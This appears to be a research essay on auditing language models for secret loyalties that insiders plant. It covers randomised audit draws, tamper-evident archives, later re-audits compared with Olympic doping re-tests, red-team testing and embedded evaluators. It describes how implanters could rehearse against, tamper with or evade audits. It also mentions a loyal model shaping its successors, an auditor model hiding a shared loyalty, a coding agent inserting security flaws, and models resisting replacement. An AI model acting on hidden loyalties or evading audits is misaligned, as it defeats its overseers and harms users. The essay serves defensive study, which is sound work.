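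Under a similar US rule, *AS 2301*, auditors should vary their procedures from year to year. For example, they might visit different sites of a company that has many, or test items outside the usual selection limits. The rule comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator whose inspection lists leaked to KPMG.

Neither standard requires a random draw. The international one leaves the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's judgement, and an experienced finance director may be able to guess an auditor's surprises from the auditor's habits. The standards are good evidence that the profession regards familiarity with an audit as a danger, but they don't show how much fraud unpredictable procedures catch.

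The international standard also requires auditors to obtain evidence that the list of journal entries (individual postings in a company's accounts) is complete before they select which ones to test. The same precaution is essential for training data, because a random sample gives no assurance about records that aren't on the list, and an informed insider may be able to keep them off it. Auditors therefore need to check that the list matches what the training run read, using logs that the training team can't edit.

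According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel said the board had also been adding random selections for its own inspections to those based on risk, to make it harder for audit firms to manage their work around the inspections. This wouldn't have stopped KPMG, which obtained the lists of audits selected for inspection.

### Who makes the draw

An insider who can influence the random draw of audit methods doesn't need to prepare for all of them. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows that an attacker can undermine randomised smoothing by tampering with the system's source of random numbers, while the numbers still pass widely used tests of randomness. The people who train the model should therefore have no control over the draw or the software that makes it.

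The developer should finish the model, record hashes of the weights and the training data, and only then draw the audit methods and samples at random. It could take the random numbers from a public source that nobody at the company controls, such as the result of a named future lottery. If it has published the rule that turns those numbers into a choice of methods and samples, anyone with access to the records can check that the auditors ran what was drawn. If the weights change later, the developer should treat the result as a new model and make a new draw.

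Nobody should be able to ask for another draw because they disliked the result. In the example with implants 1 and 2, the insider has a 55% chance of passing one draw. If an executive can have the audit rerun until the model passes, up to three draws in total, that chance rises to 91%. But if the loyalty has to pass an independent draw at each of three releases, its chance of passing all three is only 17%.

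## Does auditing later, with methods that did not yet exist, protect?

Auditors who draw their methods at random can only draw from those that exist on the day of the audit, so a loyalty that evades all of them will pass. A later audit of the archived model can still find it, using methods invented since the release. An insider can learn, steal or guess a method that somebody has already built, but can't test the loyalty against one that nobody has thought of. Auditing later therefore protects, but only slowly, and only if methods improve and the developer has kept the right evidence.

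A method developed later may still fail. Like a held-out method, it is most likely to help if it doesn't resemble the methods the implanter prepared for, for example by using evidence that earlier auditors couldn't interpret.

### What to keep

Later auditors can only examine what somebody has kept:

- **Weights.** Auditors can't run the model without them. The archive should include models that the company used only internally, since those may have helped to build the released ones.
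- **Checkpoints.** If a loyalty is missing from one saved copy of the model and present in the next, the auditors know which weeks to investigate.
- **Training data.** The archive needs the data as the training run read them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording every filter and transformation, so that investigators who find bad data can see which step let it in.
- **Reward signals.** These are the scores that the model's answers received during training. Unobjectionable answers can still teach a bias if the scores consistently favour one side.
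- **Logs and approvals.** Besides the process records described earlier, these should show who used the audit suite and how the people who approved the release expected the model to behave.

The training data may matter most. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams that could see the data found the hidden objective.

A complete record of training would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might contain for each step, including the weights before and after, the gradients, the random seeds and the batch of data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would need 200 terabytes. Saving the weights at each of a million steps would need 2 million terabytes.

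A cheaper option is to keep a moderate number of checkpoints, along with the random seeds and the order of the training data. Auditors could then repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and see whether they get the same weights. A mismatch would suggest that someone had edited the weights directly or used unrecorded data. But large training runs don't normally give exactly the same result twice. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and call for research on repeatable training.

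### Records that an insider can't quietly edit

An informed insider may have access to the archive, and has years in which to alter it. A hash chain makes alterations visible. Each log entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i).$$

Suppose the log has 10,000 entries and the insider rewrites entry 4,000. This changes the hash of that entry and of the 6,000 after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all these hashes, so a person outside the company should hold a recent one for comparison. A hash is typically 32 bytes, so the developer could easily send one out every day.

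This is easier for developers to accept than handing over the archive, because the outsider doesn't need the weights or the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a similar rule among those that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would give at least one independent body cryptographic commitments to all checkpoints and their training data, without revealing either. The rule is meant to help verify an international agreement, but it would also let a loyalty auditor check years later that nobody had replaced a checkpoint.

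Current practice seems to fall well short of this. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that claims about a model's training and release are rarely tied cryptographically to the model. A record may list the data and tests used for a model, with no proof that it describes the model it accompanies. Tan et al. propose a gate that models, datasets and software would have to pass before entering training, fine-tuning or deployment.

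A hash can show that a record hasn't changed since it was written, but an insider who writes a false record still gets a valid hash. If the insider deletes the training data, the hash can show that it is missing but can't restore it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping several copies in different places, checking them regularly, and requiring more than one person to authorise changes to a dataset. The people who train models should not also hold the archive, and an executive shouldn't be able to have it deleted without an outsider finding out.

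### What developers have promised

The clearest public promise is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcript with the weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026.

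Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights were mostly unrelated to planted loyalties. It wanted to reduce models' incentive to resist replacement, help users who value particular models, allow research on past models, and account for the possibility that models have interests of their own. It called the step small and inexpensive. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

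The promise covers the model but hardly any of the evidence a loyalty audit could use about how the model was made. Anthropic didn't mention checkpoints, training data, reward signals, logs or approvals. It also didn't say who can access the stored weights, whether outside auditors could examine them, or what happens to them if the company closes. The company may keep much more than it has promised to, but outsiders and future auditors can't rely on that, because someone could decide to delete the rest to save on storage.

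### Stored samples in sport

Anti-doping authorities have used this kind of audit for years. They test athletes' urine and blood, and store some of the samples to test again when methods improve. The World Anti-Doping Agency originally set a limit of eight years, and extended it to ten for samples collected from 2015 onwards.

The table combines figures from the International Olympic Committee (IOC, 2017), the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) and *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*. The International Testing Agency (ITA) now runs the Olympic anti-doping programme.

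| Games | Tests at the Games | Positives at the time | Samples re-analysed | Violations found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

For Beijing, *Institutional initiatives* reports 54 later violations, while the IOC reports 65. On either count, re-analysis found far more violations than the original tests had. For London it found about ten times as many, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals. Officials chose which London samples to re-analyse partly using intelligence about particular sports and countries, so the 2.7% that tested positive isn't an estimate of the share of athletes who doped.

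Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids, which laboratories caught with a test for long-term metabolites, the traces that a drug leaves as the body breaks it down. That test wasn't available in 2012. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* describes how athletes had planned around the old tests by stopping steroids early enough for the known traces to disappear before the Games. The new test roughly doubled the period in which some steroids were detectable. Re-analysis of the Beijing and London samples caught 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists. These athletes resemble an insider who has rehearsed the audit, and they were caught by a test that wasn't available when they prepared.

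Each test uses up some of an athlete's stored urine, so in 2017 the IOC preferred to save most samples until close to the deadline unless a promising new test appeared sooner. Auditors can copy a model's weights as often as they like, so they can try every new method as soon as it exists.

In other ways the comparison makes AI audits look better than they are. Chemists were looking for drugs that were already banned, and had a good idea of how the body processes them. Nobody has a comparable list of the traces a loyalty leaves. Anti-doping officials also collect the samples themselves, whereas an AI company's archive comes from the organisation under suspicion. Even in sport, the people who keep the samples aren't always trustworthy. ITA mentions more than 500 re-analyses of London samples that followed investigations into the systematic manipulation of anti-doping in Russia.

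### Does the threat of later discovery deter?

The implanter faces the same bargain as with a random audit, except that the chance of discovery, $D$, now includes discoveries years later. With $L$ as the penalty and $G$ as the gain, as before, an attempt is unattractive when

$$D\,L > (1-D)\,G.$$

Suppose a first audit detects the loyalty with probability 0.2, and ten yearly re-audits each detect it with probability 0.1. If they are all independent,

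$$D = 1-0.8\times0.9^{10}\approx 0.72.$$

A penalty of about 0.4 times the gain is then enough to deter the implanter, compared with more than four times the gain with the first audit alone.

This result depends mostly on the re-audits being independent. If all ten succeed or fail together, as they might if auditors run the same method every year, $D$ is only 28%, and the penalty has to be about 2.6 times the gain. Re-auditing whenever a method that works differently becomes available therefore matters more than re-auditing on a fixed timetable.

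The formula also assumes that discovery wipes out the gain, which holds when an audit finds the loyalty before release. A re-audit may find it only after the model has served its principal for years. If the principal has had the full benefit by then, the penalty has to be at least 1.1 times the gain instead of 0.4 times.

People may also care less about a punishment that is years away. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* reports that athletes consider follow-up testing half as strong a deterrent as the risk of being caught soon after giving a sample. If implanters felt the same, the 52 percentage points that the re-audits add would deter them about as much as 26 points in the first audit, for a total of 46%.

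*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) simulated this trade-off between more certain and faster punishment. Simulated athletes chose whether to dope under policies that varied how many samples were stored and for how long. The ordinary test caught a doped athlete 20% of the time, and the detection rate for stored samples rose to 40% after eight periods. Storing more samples and keeping them longer each reduced doping, and doing both worked best, though with diminishing returns. These results assume that tests keep improving, which is uncertain for AI audits.

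Retesting stored Olympic samples has been better at detecting doping than at deterring it. The IOC sanctioned five athletes in 2009 after re-analysing samples from the Beijing Games, yet dozens still doped before the London Games three years later. Some may have thought the tests would never improve enough to catch them, or that a medal was worth the risk.

### Finding the person responsible

Anti-doping rules hold athletes responsible for what is in their urine samples, but nothing in a model's weights identifies the person who trained a loyalty into them. The penalty in the formula only matters if investigators can trace the loyalty to somebody. If they can do so for half of the loyalties they discover, a 72% chance of discovery becomes a 36% chance of punishment.

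Auditors who detect a loyalty learn who benefits from it, but not who planted it. The principal may know nothing about it, since an admirer could have planted it, or a rival who wanted the principal to take the blame. It may also have arisen without anyone planting it. According to Forethought, xAI said that Grok 4's behaviour of consulting Elon Musk's views emerged from the model's knowledge of where it came from. Investigators therefore need to show that someone acted on purpose before they ask who. Training examples that teach the loyalty would be strong evidence of intent, as would signs that someone had tried to hide them.

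The logs and approvals can then connect the change to an account, but someone other than its owner may have used it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in which foreign spies use credentials stolen from several engineers. An investigator who trusted the logs alone would accuse the wrong people. Requiring approvals from several people helps because a thief would need several accounts, and investigators can ask each person who signed what they saw.

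Even a correct attribution may not lead to a conviction. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know no court has decided whether that law covers employees who subvert a model using access they were allowed to have. The IOC had to stop re-analysing Beijing samples after eight years, and it may likewise be too late to prosecute if auditors find a loyalty after ten. A developer could make the penalty more certain by writing it into employment contracts, for instance with a clause that lets the company reclaim shares many years later.

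### What a later audit can't undo

Finding a loyalty later doesn't reverse the harm, so later audits are of little use against one that does its damage in the first few months. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a widely used coding agent inserts subtle security flaws for nine months before its developer finds out, and everything written with it in that time becomes suspect. In the worked example, a loyalty that passes the first audit has a 73% chance of also passing three yearly re-audits.

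By then the loyalty may also have spread to newer models. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a loyal model trying to make its successors loyal has to touch the development process somewhere, for example by altering training data, influencing design decisions, tampering with checkpoints or changing the instructions that shape a successor's behaviour. Defenders therefore have a small number of places to watch, and they have reason to archive what AI systems do there as well as what people do. When auditors find a loyalty in one model, they should re-examine every later model that it helped to build or whose training data it wrote.

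The auditing agent could be one of those later models, and if it has the same loyalty, it might overlook that loyalty in its predecessor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers so that one company's systems can check another's. Using another developer's model as the auditor makes sense for the same reason.

Some people who plant loyalties don't expect to be punished. A state can bring its agent home, and an executive may expect to control the archive, the investigation or the company by the time of the audit. If the loyalty is meant to help its principal take power, success removes the people who would impose the penalty, so an audit deters only if it would find the loyalty before then. Deterrence is therefore weakest where the loyalty is most dangerous, and works best on an engineer whose career, savings and home are in the same country as the court.

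Finally, auditing methods may not improve enough. Forethought considers it an open question whether tools that read a model's internals can detect secret loyalties after training, and whether anyone can then remove them. Some improvement seems likely, because the archived model stays the same while the AI agents that audit it become more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent sometimes misread the right evidence, and a better agent might not. But the 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues also rule out efficient tests that nobody has invented yet. The proofs are limited in scope, so they leave plenty of room for progress on real language models, but that progress isn't guaranteed.

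### Distilling a suspect model

One candidate for a later method, proposed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is to distil the suspect model into one that is easier to audit. Auditors would train a second model, starting from weights they trust, to imitate the suspect's outputs. They would need only the suspect's archived weights, so they could do this years after release.

This is attractive because the implanter may have shaped the suspect's weights to look innocent but does not control the student's. The auditors could also make the student smaller or choose a design that is easier to analyze with their white-box tools.

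This helps with detection only if the loyalty passes to the student. Simple traits can pass from one model to another. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment in which a teacher that loved owls passed on the preference through sequences of numbers, but only when both models came from the same base model. Researchers later transferred a fondness for the United Kingdom between different families of models. The post calls the gap between a preference like this and a strategic loyalty large. A student that imitates only ordinary conversation may also never learn a narrow loyalty.

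A clean student therefore doesn't show that the suspect was clean, because a loyalty may not have survived distillation. To interpret the result, auditors would first have to distil model organisms with known loyalties and count how many of the students inherit them. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this, so there is no detection rate to put into the formula for deterrence.

Because the proposal to audit models later with new methods is public, an implanter working today can plan for it. Later methods therefore keep their full advantage only against models finished before anyone made the proposal.

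## How should an audit be tested if the insider knows the methods?

The developer should give the complete audit to an independent red team, let the team practise evading it, and count how many working loyalties the audit misses. The 2019 guidance on adversarial examples similarly recommends that researchers attack their own defences as hard as they can. For loyalty audits, a planted loyalty should count as missed only if it still works after the model passes, because a loyalty that no longer serves anyone is harmless. The test also has to include clean models, because an audit could catch every loyalty by flagging every model.

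### Running the test

Forethought outlined the core of such a test in a January 2026 note. A blue team builds the best data filters and audits it can, then freezes them, and a red team tries to plant the most worrying behaviour that still gets past them. If the red team fails, the researchers make its job easier, perhaps by letting it insert large amounts of bad data at any point in training, practise against the frozen audit, or inspect the model's internals partway through training. Once the red team succeeds, it freezes its own method and the blue team improves the audit.

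Banerjee and Aarne would give red teams full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time at first, then reduce these advantages round by round. The point at which the blue team starts to win shows how much a developer has to restrict its own staff for the audit to work. For loyalty audits, this order seems better than starting with a weak red team, because the money may run out before the test reaches an informed insider. A developer that can afford only one round should give the red team all these advantages.

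In practice, the test could go like this:

1. The developer states which loyalties the audit should catch, and what it assumes the implanter knows and can do.
2. The auditors fix the whole protocol, including the score that leads to an investigation.
3. A referee gives the red team the protocol, a budget of money, computing power and time, and a set number of rehearsals.
4. The red team submits its loyal models. The referee checks that each loyalty works and that each model is still good enough for a company to want to use it.
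5. The referee mixes in clean models, and the auditors examine all of them without knowing how many are loyal.
6. The referee reports the results separately for each level of knowledge that the red team had.

The reported result should include the red team's budget and number of rehearsals. Catching 18 of 20 models would be far more impressive if the red team had rehearsed a hundred times than if it had submitted its first attempts.

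In step 4, the referee checks the loyalty in deployment situations. Forethought counts a win for the red team only if the model avoids detection and then misbehaves in deployment. For loyalties that have no password, it wants some of these situations to be unknown to both teams, since real attackers and defenders can't foresee them all. If the red team knew the referee's scenarios, it could build a loyalty that worked only in those, and the test would overstate the danger.

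The red team should train the clean models in the same way and for as long as the loyal ones, but on harmless material. Otherwise, the auditors might learn only to recognise that somebody had altered a model. The red team should also give some clean models harmless oddities, because such oddities caused many of the false alarms in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

Banerjee and Aarne would hold the red-team exercises on copies of the training system, since an attack on a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions. They aren't confident that copies are realistic enough. They also don't know how to run an exercise for pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, because later training may remove whatever the red team planted. For now, a developer would mostly learn about loyalties planted in post-training, the shorter phase that shapes how a model behaves.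 Insiders also have their biggest advantage over outsiders in this phase, because most post-training data is private. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly than they check text from the web.

One proposal is to use two kinds of red team, because few teams are good at both attacking models and breaking into secure systems. Security companies that specialise in machine learning would try to subvert the models, and intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that store the weights and data. The agencies' exercise also covers the risk that an insider alters the audit or its records, which no test of the audit itself can measure.

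### Which results to report

A single catch rate hides how much the red team knew. These levels would cover the main cases:

| What the red team has | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Published research and public auditing tools | An outsider, or an employee who never looked at the audit |
| The full protocol, but no way to run it | An employee who has read the audit's code but would be noticed running it |
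| The full protocol and a set number of rehearsals | An informed insider |
| The same, plus access to the model's weights during training | An informed insider on the training team |

The report should also state what the auditors knew. Lamerton and Roger found that their black-box audits depended heavily on whether the auditor already knew who the principal was. If a test gives the auditors a short list that includes the right name, its catch rate won't apply to an audit that starts without such a list.

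When an insider can choose how to plant a loyalty, an audit's worst detection rate matters more than its average. Suppose a red team plants loyalties using ten methods, and the audit always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. The average detection rate across methods is 90%, but an insider who knows the audit will use the tenth method.

The worst result can also come from bad luck. Suppose the audit misses 10% of models regardless of design, and the red team submits five models of each of ten designs. There is a 57% chance that the audit will miss at least two of the five models for some design, which would then appear to evade the audit at least 40% of the time. The referee can check by asking the red team for another 20 models of the worst design and reporting the miss rate for those 20.

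### What a perfect score proves

Suppose that the audit catches all 20 loyal models in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$ and the models are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-m)^{20}$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14.$$

If an audit catches all 20 test models, it may still miss up to 14% of such models, or about one in seven, at 95% confidence. If it misses one of the 20, that limit rises to about 22%. To lower the limit to 5%, the audit would have to catch 59 out of 59, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299.

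The calculation is valid only if the 20 models are independent. If the red team used four designs and made five models of each, and the audit either always or never catches a given design, the test has only four independent results. An audit that catches all four designs could still miss 53% of designs in general.

Repeated rehearsals by one red team are not independent tests of an audit, because the same people may overlook the same idea each time. If a team rehearses 100 times and never gets a planted loyalty past the audit, the developer can't count 100 independent catches and claim a miss rate below 3%. Independent results have to come from different teams. If 20 teams with the same budget all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that no more than 14% of similar teams would succeed with that budget. Few developers will pay for 20 teams, so most will have to make a more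 modest claim, such as "one experienced team with three months and 100 rehearsals found no way through".

Neither figure applies to implants unlike the ones tested. An insider may know something about the company's training process that the red team didn't, or may have years to work on the problem. New red teams with different backgrounds might help with this, but a larger sample of the same implants won't.

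The same formula applies to clean models. If the auditors flag none of 20 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Suppose one in 100 of the models a company audits is loyal. Even if the audit caught every loyal model, a 14% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 7% of flagged models were loyal, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Clean models are easier to produce than loyal ones because nobody has to make a loyalty work, so the developer can lower this limit by testing many more of them. With 100 clean models and no false alarms, it falls to about 3%.

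### Publishing without giving away recipes

A full account of a successful red-team exercise would show an insider how to defeat an audit. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that the government organise the exercises and classify the results, and that participating companies share anonymised lessons. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a US National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The team showed that the defences were inadequate, and the findings led to the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command. The proposed programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add a few more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for AI developers with large federal contracts.

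If everything about the test were classified, nobody outside could check a company's claim that its audit had passed. Most of what an outsider needs isn't dangerous to publish. The referee could publish the assumptions about the implanter, the red team's budget and number of rehearsals, the types of loyalty, and the catch and false-alarm rates at each level. It could withhold how the red team built its models and which weaknesses it found, and let a few trusted reviewers read those parts. The developer's training staff shouldn't see them, at least until the auditors have fixed the weaknesses and repeated the test.

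The loyal models are useful to other researchers. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to share such models under agreed rules for responsible disclosure. For example, the referee could host the models and let outside teams audit them without releasing the weights or the training data.

### Evidence from outside the model

An insider who knows every prompt in an audit can train a model to answer them all well. If the audit instead requires a recorded source and a second person's approval for every training file, knowing this helps the insider much less. They would still have to forge a record or persuade a colleague, and either could leave evidence.

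Forethought's note compares three levels of protection. Under Plan C, a company only audits its models. Under Plan B, it also makes sure that nobody can swap the deployed model. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The note's author expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end and would use it only while a company sets up Plan A. This is one researcher's judgement in a note labelled as rough, and no experiment has yet compared the plans. The judgement fits the results of the auditing game in which only the teams with access to training data found the hidden objective.

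Origin records, often called data provenance, work best where the company controls what enters training. Banerjee and Aarne propose giving extra scrutiny to data from outside suppliers, and they want research on how a supplier could prove who had handled it. Forethought suggests using data generated midway through a training run only if the company has tracked and checked where it came from, since an insider with access to the half-trained model could tailor the data to it. Investigators can use origin records to find out who supplied an example, and auditors can use them to concentrate on the small part of the data that few people have seen, but the records don't show that an example is harmless.

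Banerjee and Aarne also propose canary testing, in which the company plants known malicious samples that its data filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. The canaries work like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, as long as nobody on the training team knows which ones are in today's data. A developer could similarly check its auditors by occasionally giving them a model with a known loyalty alongside the real ones.

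Multi-party approval prevents any one person from changing a dataset, editing the audit or putting a new model into use, so an insider must deceive or recruit others. If each person approached has a 20% chance of reporting it, trying to recruit three gives a 49% chance that at least one will. Approval is weaker against deception, because a busy reviewer may sign off on a change without examining it. Banerjee therefore recommends regular reviews after the fact, including external audits of how the company chooses its main model. He also wants the alignment team and the red team to be able to read the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) and its change history. The prompt also needs protection, because someone could use it to introduce a password that activates a loyalty.

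The people who train models shouldn't be able to run, edit or schedule the audit, and the auditors shouldn't be able to change the weights. If a trainer ran the audit anyway, it would then be easy to notice, though a trainer could still practice evading the audit outside the company.

An insider could also tamper with the audit tools, so Kwon and colleagues want governments to make sure that evaluation tools don't come from the developer of the system they evaluate.

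These security measures slow down the people who build models, and Banerjee and Aarne think that is why companies don't adopt them. But Banerjee thinks the measures mainly need to be implemented, whereas model auditing and data filtering still need much more research. A developer could therefore start on the measures now, without waiting for better detectors.

### What if the implanter is an executive?

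Executives may control both the audit and the company's other safeguards. A chief executive can appoint the head of audit, choose who approves changes, grant exceptions to the access rules and hire the outside auditor.

Kwon and colleagues reply that the rules on access to training systems should apply to executives too. Under the "zero-trust" approach they recommend, a system verifies every request, whatever the requester's position. This stops an executive from quietly using the system, but someone still has to maintain the rules, and that person probably works for the executive.

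An executive who wants to plant a loyalty usually needs other people to do the work. An order to skip an approval or delete a log creates a witness, and an outsider who holds a hash of the log can detect the deletion. These safeguards work only if witnesses can report to someone who doesn't answer to the executive, such as a regulator or an outside auditor the executive can't dismiss. An executive who also controls the board and the outside auditor can defeat any procedure described here.

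### Who would do the auditing in late 2026?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Both companies have since announced arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, so they can't hold shares in the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can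 question in public. Other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The ban on customer data would make a loyalty audit harder, because a narrow loyalty may appear only in rare real conversations, and evaluators who can't search those conversations have to guess what they look like.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors, and whether training encourages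 this. Apollo will see training data and records of changes made during training, which a loyalty audit would also need, but none of these projects is a loyalty audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the work closest to a test of an audit. In a six-week review, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. OpenAI has also worked with METR on a stress test of its monitoring systems and plans another.

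Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

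The rule about unapproved employees is a particular problem for loyalty audits because an engineer who suspects a senior colleague of planting a loyalty couldn't discuss it with the assessors in confidence. Employees may already be wary. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

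Government requirements are weak so far. In late September, the White House presented a voluntary accord in which companies agree to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC notes that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an executive who had planted a loyalty could help choose who looks for it. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028.

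The reported terms for these programmes mostly concern what the evaluators may see and publish. A loyalty audit also needs a rule about what the company's staff may learn about the evaluators' methods. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms includes no such rule. OpenAI's protocol has headings on the secure workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none on this question. Evaluators who work on a company's own hardware should assume that an insider can learn their methods. They could ask the company for a log of everyone who has viewed or run their tests, and keep a copy of the log outside the company.
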